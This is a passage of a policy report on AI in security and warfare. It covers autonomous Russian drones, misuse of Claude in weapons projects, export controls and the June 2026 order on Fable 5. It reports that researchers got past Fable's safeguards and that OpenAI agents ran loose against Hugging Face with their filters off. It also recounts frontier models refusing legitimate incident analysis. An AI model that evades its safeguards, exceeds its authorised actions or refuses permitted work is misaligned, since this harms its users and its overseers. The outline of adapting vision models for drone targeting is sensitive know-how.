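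Weapons are also harder to patch because an army cannot take them out of service in the middle of a war. One programme in the 2018 GAO audit was supposed to install fixes within 21 days but needed months to test them. It would gain little from a model that writes a fix in 45 minutes, and more from AI that shortened the testing, for example by running the new software through thousands of simulated missions. Certifiers would first have to accept those simulations as evidence, and they have good reason to be careful with software that fires missiles.

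Machine-checked proofs look more promising here than faster patching. A controller's software is often small and changes little, so a proof can stay valid for years, and a manufacturer can finish it before selling the machine. A proof could also support recertification by showing that a fix leaves certain behaviour unchanged. For machines already in use, though, the owner would have to install the proved version, which requires the same testing and wait for a stoppage as a patch.

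### Who benefits

Defenders without much money can still gain from AI if they share software or services with someone who has it. The PHP Foundation is badly short of money, but outside grants paid for its first audit in years and later for a dedicated security team, announced in May (PHP Foundation, 2026). Anyone who downloads PHP gets the resulting fixes free. A company whose website is hosted by a large firm may have been protected from PHP2Shell before it knew about the flaws.

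The tools themselves are harder to use. DARPA released four of the seven contest systems immediately and promised the other three within weeks, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025), but somebody has to run them and check the results. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) first gave the company's strongest hacking model to selected partners, and in October Anthropic opened three levels of access to qualifying security professionals. There are sound reasons to restrict such a model, but a firm with no security staff will have nobody who qualifies for access.

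Woodward and Rogoyski cite an IBM study in which organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security saved an average of more than $2 million per breach. This does not prove that AI produced the savings, because organisations that can afford these tools probably also have better staff and newer equipment. The head of the NCSC expects AI to first expose organisations that have neglected the basics.

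So far, AI has mainly helped skilled defenders and people whose software somebody else updates. Somebody else may update the fruit company's website, but its forklifts and cooling system will benefit only if their makers are still in business, still write fixes and send someone to install them.

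## Field evidence of military AI spreading

Weapons makers can also use software that others write. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian examiners concluded that onboard software had been choosing the target, and that it ran on a small civilian computer made by the American company Nvidia. *The New York Times* reported their findings in August.

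### Drones without an operator

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the examiners' reasons. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap one-way attack drone, flying in a group of about six. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and they sent no radio signals. Inside, the examiners found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars each. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the examiners could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course. They said the computer's code showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

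The examiners think an operator sent the drone towards a particular petrol station and left the software to pick out a target there, such as a propane tank. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching its target. The deaths are therefore good evidence that Russia flies such drones over cities, but little evidence of how well the drones recognise a propane tank.

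The missing antenna is the strongest evidence of autonomy, because nobody can steer a drone by radio if it cannot receive a signal. The evidence about the code is weaker, because Ukraine is a party to the war and outsiders have to rely on its examiners' account of what the code does. Reporters photographed the Nvidia computers in two wrecked drones, but the published article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

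Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a person in the loop. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a possible earlier case in May 2025, when seven V2U attack drones left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted that June and July contained mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have intervened. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem, so they are better evidence of full autonomy than the May attack.

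Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukrainian forces were also testing software that selects targets by itself in Crimea. Until now, Russia and Ukraine have used machine vision on a large scale only for the last part of an attack, after an operator has chosen the target.

Wreckage is also a skewed sample, because a drone that explodes as planned destroys much of the evidence, while one that fails to explode may reach examiners nearly intact. Examiners can learn what Russia has built, but not how many such drones it has launched or how often they hit a target.

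### From a civilian model to a targeting component

According to CSIS, the V2U's computer reportedly runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a publicly available model that finds objects in images. The public version recognises 80 kinds of everyday object, including people, cars and boats. A small version has about 7 million weights and takes up 14 megabytes. A language model with 100 billion weights is roughly 14,000 times larger.

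To make such a model part of a weapon, a developer starts with the general version, which can already pick out edges, shapes and common vehicles. People mark and label the objects that matter in battlefield video, and further training on those images adjusts the model's weights until it recognises the new categories. This takes far less data and computing than training a model from nothing. The developer then loads the result onto a small computer connected to the drone's camera and flight controls. Drone developers and robot makers buy the same computers because they are light, cheap and fast enough to process video without a data centre.

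In 2026, Anthropic caught a Russian team using its Claude model. The team was building software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. It collected Ukrainian combat footage from the internet, sorted the objects in it into "enemy" and "friendly", and rented a computer to train a model on them. Anthropic judged that the team members were freelancers who did both civilian and military work. They had tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards, but Anthropic did not report any flights.

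The last step has to be repeated as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage. The Russian company Kronshtadt advertises a system called Mushtra-E that collects new pictures, retrains the model and sends it back to the drones. It accepts only data from the customer's own aircraft, which would make data poisoning harder. It is uncertain how well the system works. CSIS found that Kronshtadt had repeatedly promised more than it delivered, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

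Sometimes a whole civilian product may also move into military use. The operator of a Lancet, a more expensive Russian attack drone, said in an interview that a feature called "Ira" takes over in the final approach. The Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, sells civilian drones with software called IRRA, which looks for fires and for faults in energy equipment. CSIS infers that the two are the same. The similar names make this plausible, but confirming it would require comparing the software.

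The term "AI drone" covers a wide range of machines. With the ordinary Molniya, an operator locks onto a target, and the software keeps the drone pointed at a moving patch that stands out from the background, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software cannot tell a tank from a tractor, and it is simple enough to include in every mass-produced Molniya. Claims about more advanced abilities need more care. For example, Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet strike on a sea drone thought that a person had steered the Lancet to the end.

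### Where the parts came from

Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons, which held more than 5,350 parts in January 2026. CSIS identified 705 drone processors, memory units and sensors that could support AI, and found that companies headquartered in the United States had supplied more than half of them.

| Kind of part | Number recovered | Share from US companies |
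|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% |
| Memory | 122 | 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% |

Chinese companies accounted for less than 9 per cent of CSIS's total, yet Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that Ukrainian intelligence found mostly Chinese parts in the V2U drone. The findings can be reconciled because CSIS counted only parts relevant to AI, while the V2U also has Chinese motors and batteries. Even its Nvidia processor sat on a Chinese circuit board. CSIS also classified parts by where the company was headquartered, so an American chip that a Chinese dealer sold to Russia counts as American.

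CSIS's count of 705 parts includes every processor that could in theory run AI, so it is not evidence of 705 AI drones. CSIS identified far fewer processors designed to run AI, including Jetson Orin kits from a V2U and a Shahed-136 (an Iranian-designed attack drone) and an older Jetson in a ZALA reconnaissance drone.

Much of the trade in computer hardware reaches Russia through third countries. After 2022, direct chip exports from Western countries to Russia fell sharply, while shipments from China and Hong Kong grew. Indian companies, which can legally sell such goods to Russia, supplied servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips and other components, some through drug makers. A computer costing a few hundred dollars is even harder to track than a server, because thousands of legitimate customers buy the same model.

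Procurement records can also mislead. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find Chinese middlemen for European goods and to write enquiries that hid the final customer. One order was for German-made magnetic sensors, which the manager said were for civilian biomedical work. An investigator with only the order would think the buyer was a medical laboratory. Procurement records also give little evidence of the spread of AI software, even when they show the spread of the computers that run it, because downloaded models do not pass through customs.

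### Weapons projects that used Claude

AI companies can see some of what customs officers miss. In September 2026, Anthropic described six weapons-related cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them, people used Claude to design weapons or write weapons software. The other two involved the Moscow buyer and a Chinese writer of intelligence briefings who was trying to identify the suppliers of parts for a foreign microwave weapon.

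The Yemeni group comes closest to being a non-state force that uses a frontier developer's model to build weapons. It worked in the north of the country, much of which the Houthi movement controls, though Anthropic did not name the movement. The group was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of other missiles. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another checking it and a third doing research. The group fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

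Anthropic linked one Chinese user of Claude to the Academy of Military Sciences, the Chinese armed forces' main research institute. This user built about 16 software modules for jamming and attacking air defences. The software ranked which of an opponent's radars and missile sites to suppress first. Partway through, the user changed the practice scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Another Chinese user wrote a specification for an anti-torpedo weapon and a proposal of more than 200 pages, using Claude as a hostile reviewer between drafts.

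In these four cases, Claude saved skilled people a lot of work but did not replace them, since they already had the hardware and knew how to use it. The time saved could still matter a great deal to a group with three missile projects and few programmers.

As with its intrusion cases, Anthropic saw the attempts more clearly than the results. It could see the Yemeni group ask for code and complain about a failed launch, but it could see little of the workshop where people were building the rocket. It could not verify the Russian swarm builders' claim of government funding. Bans may also come too late, because the Yemeni group had already made a simulation kit that works without Claude.

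### How capable the downloadable models are

To find out how much such users could gain, Anthropic built its own tests. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), AI models wrote flight software for simulated drones, saw how each flight went and improved the code. Other tests asked them to work out where a photograph came from, or where somebody lived from a week of their posts. Kimi K3, the open-weight model from Moonshot AI, trailed the best closed models by very different amounts:

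| Task | Best closed model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 15% |
| Hit a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 1.6% |
| Drop a load within five metres of a still target | nearly 100% | 83% |
| The same with a target moving at three metres a second | 77% | 53% |
| Typical error in locating a photograph | 37 km | 385 km |
| Typical error in locating a writer's home | 20 km | 26 km |

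The gap was small for finding people from their writing and for simple drops, but very large for guiding a drone into a moving vehicle. Cheap drones can make up for some of this gap. If the hit rates in the first row held for real drones at $300 each, the Molniya's original price, a hit would cost $375 with the best model's software and $2,000 with Kimi K3's, both far below the roughly $50,000 price of a single Lancet. But real targets are rarely brightly coloured vehicles parked in empty fields, and no model consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys.

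Anthropic considers the results a lower bound, because the models worked alone, without the internet or a human engineer. That is reasonable for the software but less certain for the finished weapon, since simulated drones don't have hardware problems such as loose wires or dirty lenses. Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot AI, also uses these results to argue for keeping advanced chips from authoritarian states.

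### Open-weight models in military use

Armed forces have good reasons to choose downloadable models, which they can run on their own computers without the developer reading their questions or closing their account. CSIS reports that Russia adapts Meta's Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek for government and military use. These are mostly language models, better suited to reading reports than to steering drones. Russia's AI strategy openly relies on adapting other developers' models rather than trying to build the world's best.

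The best-known case in China is ChatBIT. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Sciences, had built it by training an early version of Meta's Llama model to gather intelligence and answer military questions. Meta replied that its terms forbade this, but the terms could not stop people who already had the model from using it. The ChatBIT paper described research, so it is weak evidence that Chinese troops use such a model. A more recent case involves the user who prepared the Taiwan scenario. According to Anthropic, that user also connected the targeting software to a model on an internal network. Anthropic did not identify the model, but it was probably open-weight, since few other kinds can run on such a network.

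An AI company can't easily stop a system that was built with its model but runs on local ones. A consultant used Claude to write software for Mali's state intelligence service to monitor some 25 million SIM cards, and the finished system ran on local models. When Anthropic banned the consultant, the programming help ended but the system kept working.

There is less evidence for non-state groups. The Yemeni group combined Claude with a freely available autopilot, which is ordinary software and not an AI model. Developers cannot see who runs an open-weight model, so non-state groups could commonly use such models and still leave few traces. However, several of the users Anthropic caught had made an effort to get around its regional blocks, even though they could have downloaded a Chinese model for free. Their choice suggests that in 2026 closed models were still enough better, or easier to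 use, to justify the risk of exposure.

### How far open-weight models trail

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind (about three months) and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists a 16 October finding that put it at six to seven months.

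Timing explains part of the difference. Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after Epoch AI's cyber finding and promised to release its weights by 4 November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model scored 55 on a general index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. No open-weight model had come so close before. A cyber measurement that included it might well be lower.

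But the two also measure different things. A general index averages many tests, some of them public, and developers can prepare for a public test, even unintentionally. *How far behind are open models* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Mistakes also matter more in hacking than in answering questions, because a single mistake can end a long attack.

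Other measurements fall in between. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cyber lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

A shorter lag can still leave as large a difference in ability, because the difference also depends on how fast models improve. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, as AISI once estimated, a model six and a half months behind can complete tasks a little over half as long as the leader's. At AISI's later estimate of 4.7 months, the same model can complete tasks about 38 per cent as long. All these lags start from public release, so they leave out unreleased models, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face.

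AI models that trail the leader can still threaten people who run old software. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a model from a Chinese developer of open-weight models, had produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. For drones, the lag in language models may hardly matter. The V2U needs a small vision model, and good ones have been free for years.

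### What is harder to copy

Good battlefield data is much scarcer than models. The Lancet's software seems to have improved because ZALA had more and better pictures of Ukrainian and Western vehicles, which it could collect only by flying over them. Some data spreads, as the Russian freelancers found footage on the internet. But armies mostly publish clips of their successes, and training a model also requires footage of misses, bad weather and the latest camouflage.

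Training crews takes longer still. Volunteers in Russia founded Project Archangel in 2022 and later opened drone schools in about 20 cities, where courses usually last two to three months. In August 2024 the defence ministry created Rubicon, a unit whose members both fight and teach, and Ukrainian units noticed an abrupt change in Russian tactics. CSIS concludes that training, more than hardware alone, determines what happens on the battlefield. Training may matter less if drones do more of the flying themselves, but even a drone without a pilot needs people to plan its route, prepare it, launch it and investigate crashes.

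A working drone becomes a useful weapon when it can be produced in large numbers. Volunteers first built the Molniya in garages from foam and plywood, and it became important after the Russian government paid for mass production. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version, compared with about 400 Lancets. Adding a Jetson computer could double the price of a $300 drone, which may help explain why versions that choose their own targets were still experimental a year later.

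Governments can choose to share weapons production with other countries. Iran gave Russia its Shahed drones and the expertise to build them, and Russian engineers improved the design. According to reports cited by CSIS, Iran then used Russian-built versions against the United Arab Emirates in 2026. This exchange required factories, engineers and the agreement of both governments, so it could not have been done by copying a file.

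The small chips that run a finished model in a drone are cheap and hard to keep from anyone, but training a large model takes thousands of far more expensive ones. Russia admits in its own strategy that it is short of these. The shortage limits its ability to build a frontier model, but it can still retrain a free one.

All four limits matter most to an army that must launch thousands of drones a month for years. They protect much less against a small group planning one attack, because the group needs only one working drone and can take as long as it likes to build it.

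## The record of attempts to control software and AI models

Shortages of battlefield data, trained crews and factories slow the spread of military AI. Governments also try to slow it with export controls, which require a company to get a licence before sending a technology to foreign people or countries. The United States restricted exports of encryption software long before it tried to restrict AI models, and those earlier controls lasted long enough for their effects to be visible.

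### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition because it did not want adversaries to have messages that American spies could not read. The only versions companies could easily export were weak, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days by using about 120 computers to try possible values. The 128-bit keys that Americans could buy had about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values.

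Strong encryption spread anyway. The American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon turned up abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. The rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's code as a book, which anyone overseas could scan back into a computer. Woodward and Rogoyski also credit academic publication and pressure from industry. By 2000 the government had dismantled most of the restrictions.

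Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the controls failed, which is true of stopping the spread of knowledge about strong encryption but less true of limiting its use. Anyone determined could get PGP, but most people abroad used whatever encryption came with their browser, and for years that was weak. So the controls probably delayed strong encryption for ordinary users more than for spies and criminals. They also left a vulnerability, because web software kept supporting the weak export keys long after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

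A good programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper, but training a frontier model also takes thousands of chips and a great deal of money. The record of attempts to control encryption is therefore a better guide to what happens after a developer publishes a model's weights than to what happens while the developer keeps them private.

### Intrusion software and the Wassenaar Arrangement

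The countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control, and each country then puts those controls into its own law. In December 2013, the 41 members added "intrusion software" to the lists, meaning software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections to take data or make a program run external instructions. They wanted to stop companies such as Italy's Hacking Team from selling spyware to repressive governments.

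The entry covered the tools for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, rather than the software itself. But a researcher who wants to prove a flaw is real writes an exploit that does much the same thing as spyware. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, security companies objected that an American who found a flaw in a foreign product might need a licence to explain it to the manufacturer. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty.

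The Commerce Department abandoned its draft and returned to negotiations with the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response, and the American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry. The spyware trade continued in the meantime. Italy gave Hacking Team a broad export licence and withdrew it only in 2016, after a leak of the company's emails. Israel, home of the spyware maker NSO Group, is not a member.

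The revised entry gives governments that want to refuse a sale a legal way to do so. But the drafters had defined the software by what it does, and attackers and defenders do many of the same things. A rule against AI models that can find vulnerabilities would have the same problem.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration put AI model weights under export control for the first time. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule was meant to prevent uses including military applications, weapons of mass destruction and cyber-attacks. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, because a licence cannot stop people from obtaining capabilities they can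 already download.

Most of the rule was about chips. Eighteen close allies could buy them fairly freely, countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none, and all other countries could buy up to a limit. Several allies in the middle group were angry about it.

Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, another law firm. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued guidance that still referred to a "non-enforcement policy" (BIS 2026). According to Hogan Lovells, the policy left exporters unsure about an older licence requirement for selling advanced chips to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries. The requirement had moved into the new rule, and exporters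 needed the guidance to learn that it still applied.

The rule is therefore evidence of how quickly a change of government can undo a control, but it did not operate long enough to show whether licences can keep weights from spreading.

### What a computing threshold misses

A threshold in operations has one great attraction, which is that a developer can calculate the number before training starts. The usual approximation is:

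*training operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens*

A model with 100 billion weights needs about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold. If the model uses only some of its weights for each token, this estimate counts only those. No one can test what the model can do until it exists.

But the number of training operations has become a poor measure of a model's ability. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. The Diffusion Rule's control on weights would not have covered them, even if the rule had still been in force.

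The reason is that developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an older estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. In the 23 months between the Diffusion Rule and Kaplan's statement, the computing needed would have fallen by a factor of 31 at the faster rate and 7 at the slower. To keep covering the same level of ability, regulators would have had to lower the threshold to somewhere between 3 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 operations, without knowing which figure in that range was right.

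A lower threshold also covers more models that nobody is worried about. Anthropic's proposal for regulation sets its threshold at 10^25 and limits the paperwork by exempting small companies. Enforcement is also difficult. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computing used for Claude models had usually been too high, so a regulator would need the developer's records to know whether a model exceeded the threshold.

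Kaplan still considers computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If so, it may be better to regulate the number of chips a company has than the number of operations used to produce any one of its models.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations that used it to secure software. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told the company by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model.

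Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that Anthropic did so by midnight.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later ran the same requests on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration.

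This account comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake in the dispute, and the government published no technical case to compare it with. The government's procedure does not inspire much confidence either. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none needed to.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and extended this to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon method more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had also promised government testers earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about ways round its safeguards, and computing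 power for their research.

The letter cut off access far more effectively than the encryption rules ever had, but it seems to have done little to protect against attack. If weaker models could do the same work, an attacker who lost Fable for 18 days could use one of those instead. The organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws had no equally good substitute. The government gained better access for its testers, although Anthropic had been cooperating with them for nearly two years and might have agreed to more without being shut down.

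### Access to a service and possession of weights

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment, but never one this broad. The letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but also applied the licence requirement to Canadians and Danes.

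American law treats some transfers inside the country as exports. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the transfer counts as an export to the engineer's home country. Giving the engineer a model's weights would probably count too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt does not, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Under the regulations, such an export requires a "release" of technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that potential access alone is not a release.

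The government's best reply is that distillation needs only what the user sees. The essay counters that an engineer can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules on foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), adds that BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

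The order's legality was disputed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described the legal authority for it as plausible but the facts as unclear. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, a week before the government lifted it.

The practical differences matter more for security than the legal ones:

| | Access to a hosted model | A copy of the weights |
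|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | Answers | The model |
| Can anyone stop the use later? | Yes, within hours | No |
| Who can watch for misuse? | The developer | Nobody, if the user runs it privately |
| Common ways round a control | False accounts, resellers, distillation | Theft, or downloading a similar model |

R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to check, such as serial numbers, storerooms and sites to visit. Tech Policy Press points out that a hosted model usually stays on a server in the United States while foreigners use it, so nothing crosses a border in the ordinary sense. But a data centre is a physical place, and the June order worked immediately because Anthropic could switch the service off there. The company could not tell one customer from another, a problem that better identity checks would largely fix.

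### The case for withholding a model

The best argument for restricting AI models is that attackers differ in which models they can get. A state may be able to steal a model or train its own. A criminal with a laptop and little technical training has to use what is publicly available, and may wait months for an open-weight model as good as the best closed one. Defenders can use those months to fix flaws. PHP's maintainers took 71 days to fix the flaws that AI-assisted audits had found, so a three-month lead would have covered their work, though not the time website owners then needed to install the fixes.

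Withholding model weights for too long is also easier to correct than publishing them too early, because a developer can release weights later but cannot recall them once they are public. The case for withholding holds even if the restriction is temporary or does not stop the most capable attackers.

### The case against

Opponents of restrictions say they mostly delay the people who obey them. Their best example comes from Hugging Face, which had to investigate more than 17,000 recorded actions by OpenAI's runaway agents in July. Its staff first gave the records to commercial frontier models, which refused to help because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers, which also spared them from sending the evidence to another company. The attacking agents did not face such refusals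 because their own filters were off.

Restrictions can also drive customers away. After the June order, CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, wrote that the US government had hurt defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were trying out. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, dozens of European governments, companies and other bodies had moved or planned to move away from large American technology firms.

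Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Partly for that reason, Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. The motives are similar for AI, but few countries could respond the same way, because training frontier models year after year costs far more than building Europe's satellites did. Most countries that want independence will therefore run open-weight models developed elsewhere, the best of which are Chinese.

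In July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others replied in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Nvidia sells the chips that run such models and Meta has published many of its own, so both had a stake in the outcome, as did OpenAI and Anthropic, which urged the opposite in the same week. But the companies had a point about enforcement. A US law could stop an American hospital from downloading Kimi K3 but would have no effect on a hacker in another country who already had a copy.

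### A model of who gets delayed

The two arguments are mostly about different groups of people, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) puts those groups into one mathematical model. When a developer withholds an AI model, sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for a substitute, and so can defenders. Opportunistic attackers just use whatever is easy to get.

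For adversaries and defenders, the chance of having found an adequate substitute after *t* years is:

*chance = 1 − e^(−λt)*

The rate λ is higher for a group that finds substitutes faster, and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year of withholding, 61 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the weights at the start would therefore have helped the remaining 39 per cent of adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders, as well as nearly all the opportunists, who had no other source.

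Whether publication is a good idea depends on what each group does with the model. Commey adds up the benefits over time and subtracts the harm, which grows faster than in proportion as attackers get further ahead of defenders. Casual misuse adds more harm. Open weights also carry a one-time cost because nobody can recall them. A higher score is better:

| Policy | Score at the starting values | Share of 2,048 combinations in which it scored best |
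|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts the model and controls access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders get it first, then everyone gets the weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards, at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with few restrictions, at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The 2,048 combinations vary 13 of the model's inputs, including the two rates, the amount of casual misuse and how much defenders gain from wide access. Controlled access does best when casual misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes. As adversaries get faster, the case for publishing gets stronger, because withholding no longer keeps much from them.

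Giving defenders the model first helps only if they have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need five months on average, adversaries need 13 and public release comes after 21, the chance that defenders are protected in time is about 72 per cent. In Commey's bleaker example, defenders need two years, adversaries need three months and public release comes after one year. The chance is then 11 per cent, and delaying the release further would hardly raise it. Owners of factory equipment, who may wait most of a year to install a fix, seem closer to the defenders in the second example.

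The table's results depend on assumed inputs, so they do not establish that open weights are the best option. When Commey allowed the inputs to vary more widely, controlled access scored best in 32.3 per cent of combinations and safeguarded open weights in 33.4 per cent. The starting values also assume that the safeguards on open weights prevent 62 per cent of casual misuse. That figure looks much too high for a model like Kimi K3, whose safeguards hardly interfered with the British and American testers who used it for attacks.

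The model is useful for identifying the numbers that people in this argument should be trying to find out. Nobody has measured how long each group takes to get an adequate substitute, which is different from the lag between release dates. Kimi K3's weights came out eleven days after Kimi K3 itself, but Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, so a small hospital could download the weights that day and still be unable to use them.

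### Controlling chips, customers and uses

A third group would put less effort into controlling models. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects made in a handful of factories, nobody can copy one by downloading it, and a company needs thousands to train a frontier model. Sellers can also check who their customers are and how they plan to use the technology. In July 2026 an association of small technology companies urged the US government to base safeguards on a model's abilities, users and deployment, rather than on whether it has been published. Rasser (2026) calls for a standard way to evaluate models and remedies that fit the size of the problem in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

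The US government already does some of this with chips. Since January 2026, it has reviewed applications case by case for sales to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. It previously refused nearly all of them. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, an independent laboratory must test every shipment, and the buyer must keep banned parties from using the chips remotely. Remote use had become an obvious way around the rules because a Chinese company could rent chips in a third country without importing any. On 15 November, BIS (2026) issued a rule to prevent this.

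Smuggling is harder to stop. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes long supply chains through many countries and an enforcement bureau with very limited resources. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location.

Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* describes a method that uses the speed of light to check a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. If someone has smuggled the chip to a place 2,500 kilometres from the server, the round trip takes at least 25 milliseconds, and the smuggler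 can only lengthen it. The method has worked in demonstrations on Nvidia's H100 chips.

Verifying a chip's location by timing its replies has limits. A smuggler who extracts the secret key can leave a cheap device near the server to answer in the chip's place. A slow connection may make an honest owner look like a smuggler. For chips on networks with no outside connection, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to in-person inspections. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law objects that the new feature could itself contain vulnerabilities. That worry is reasonable for any feature that accepts outside commands, but less so for one that only answers a timing message.

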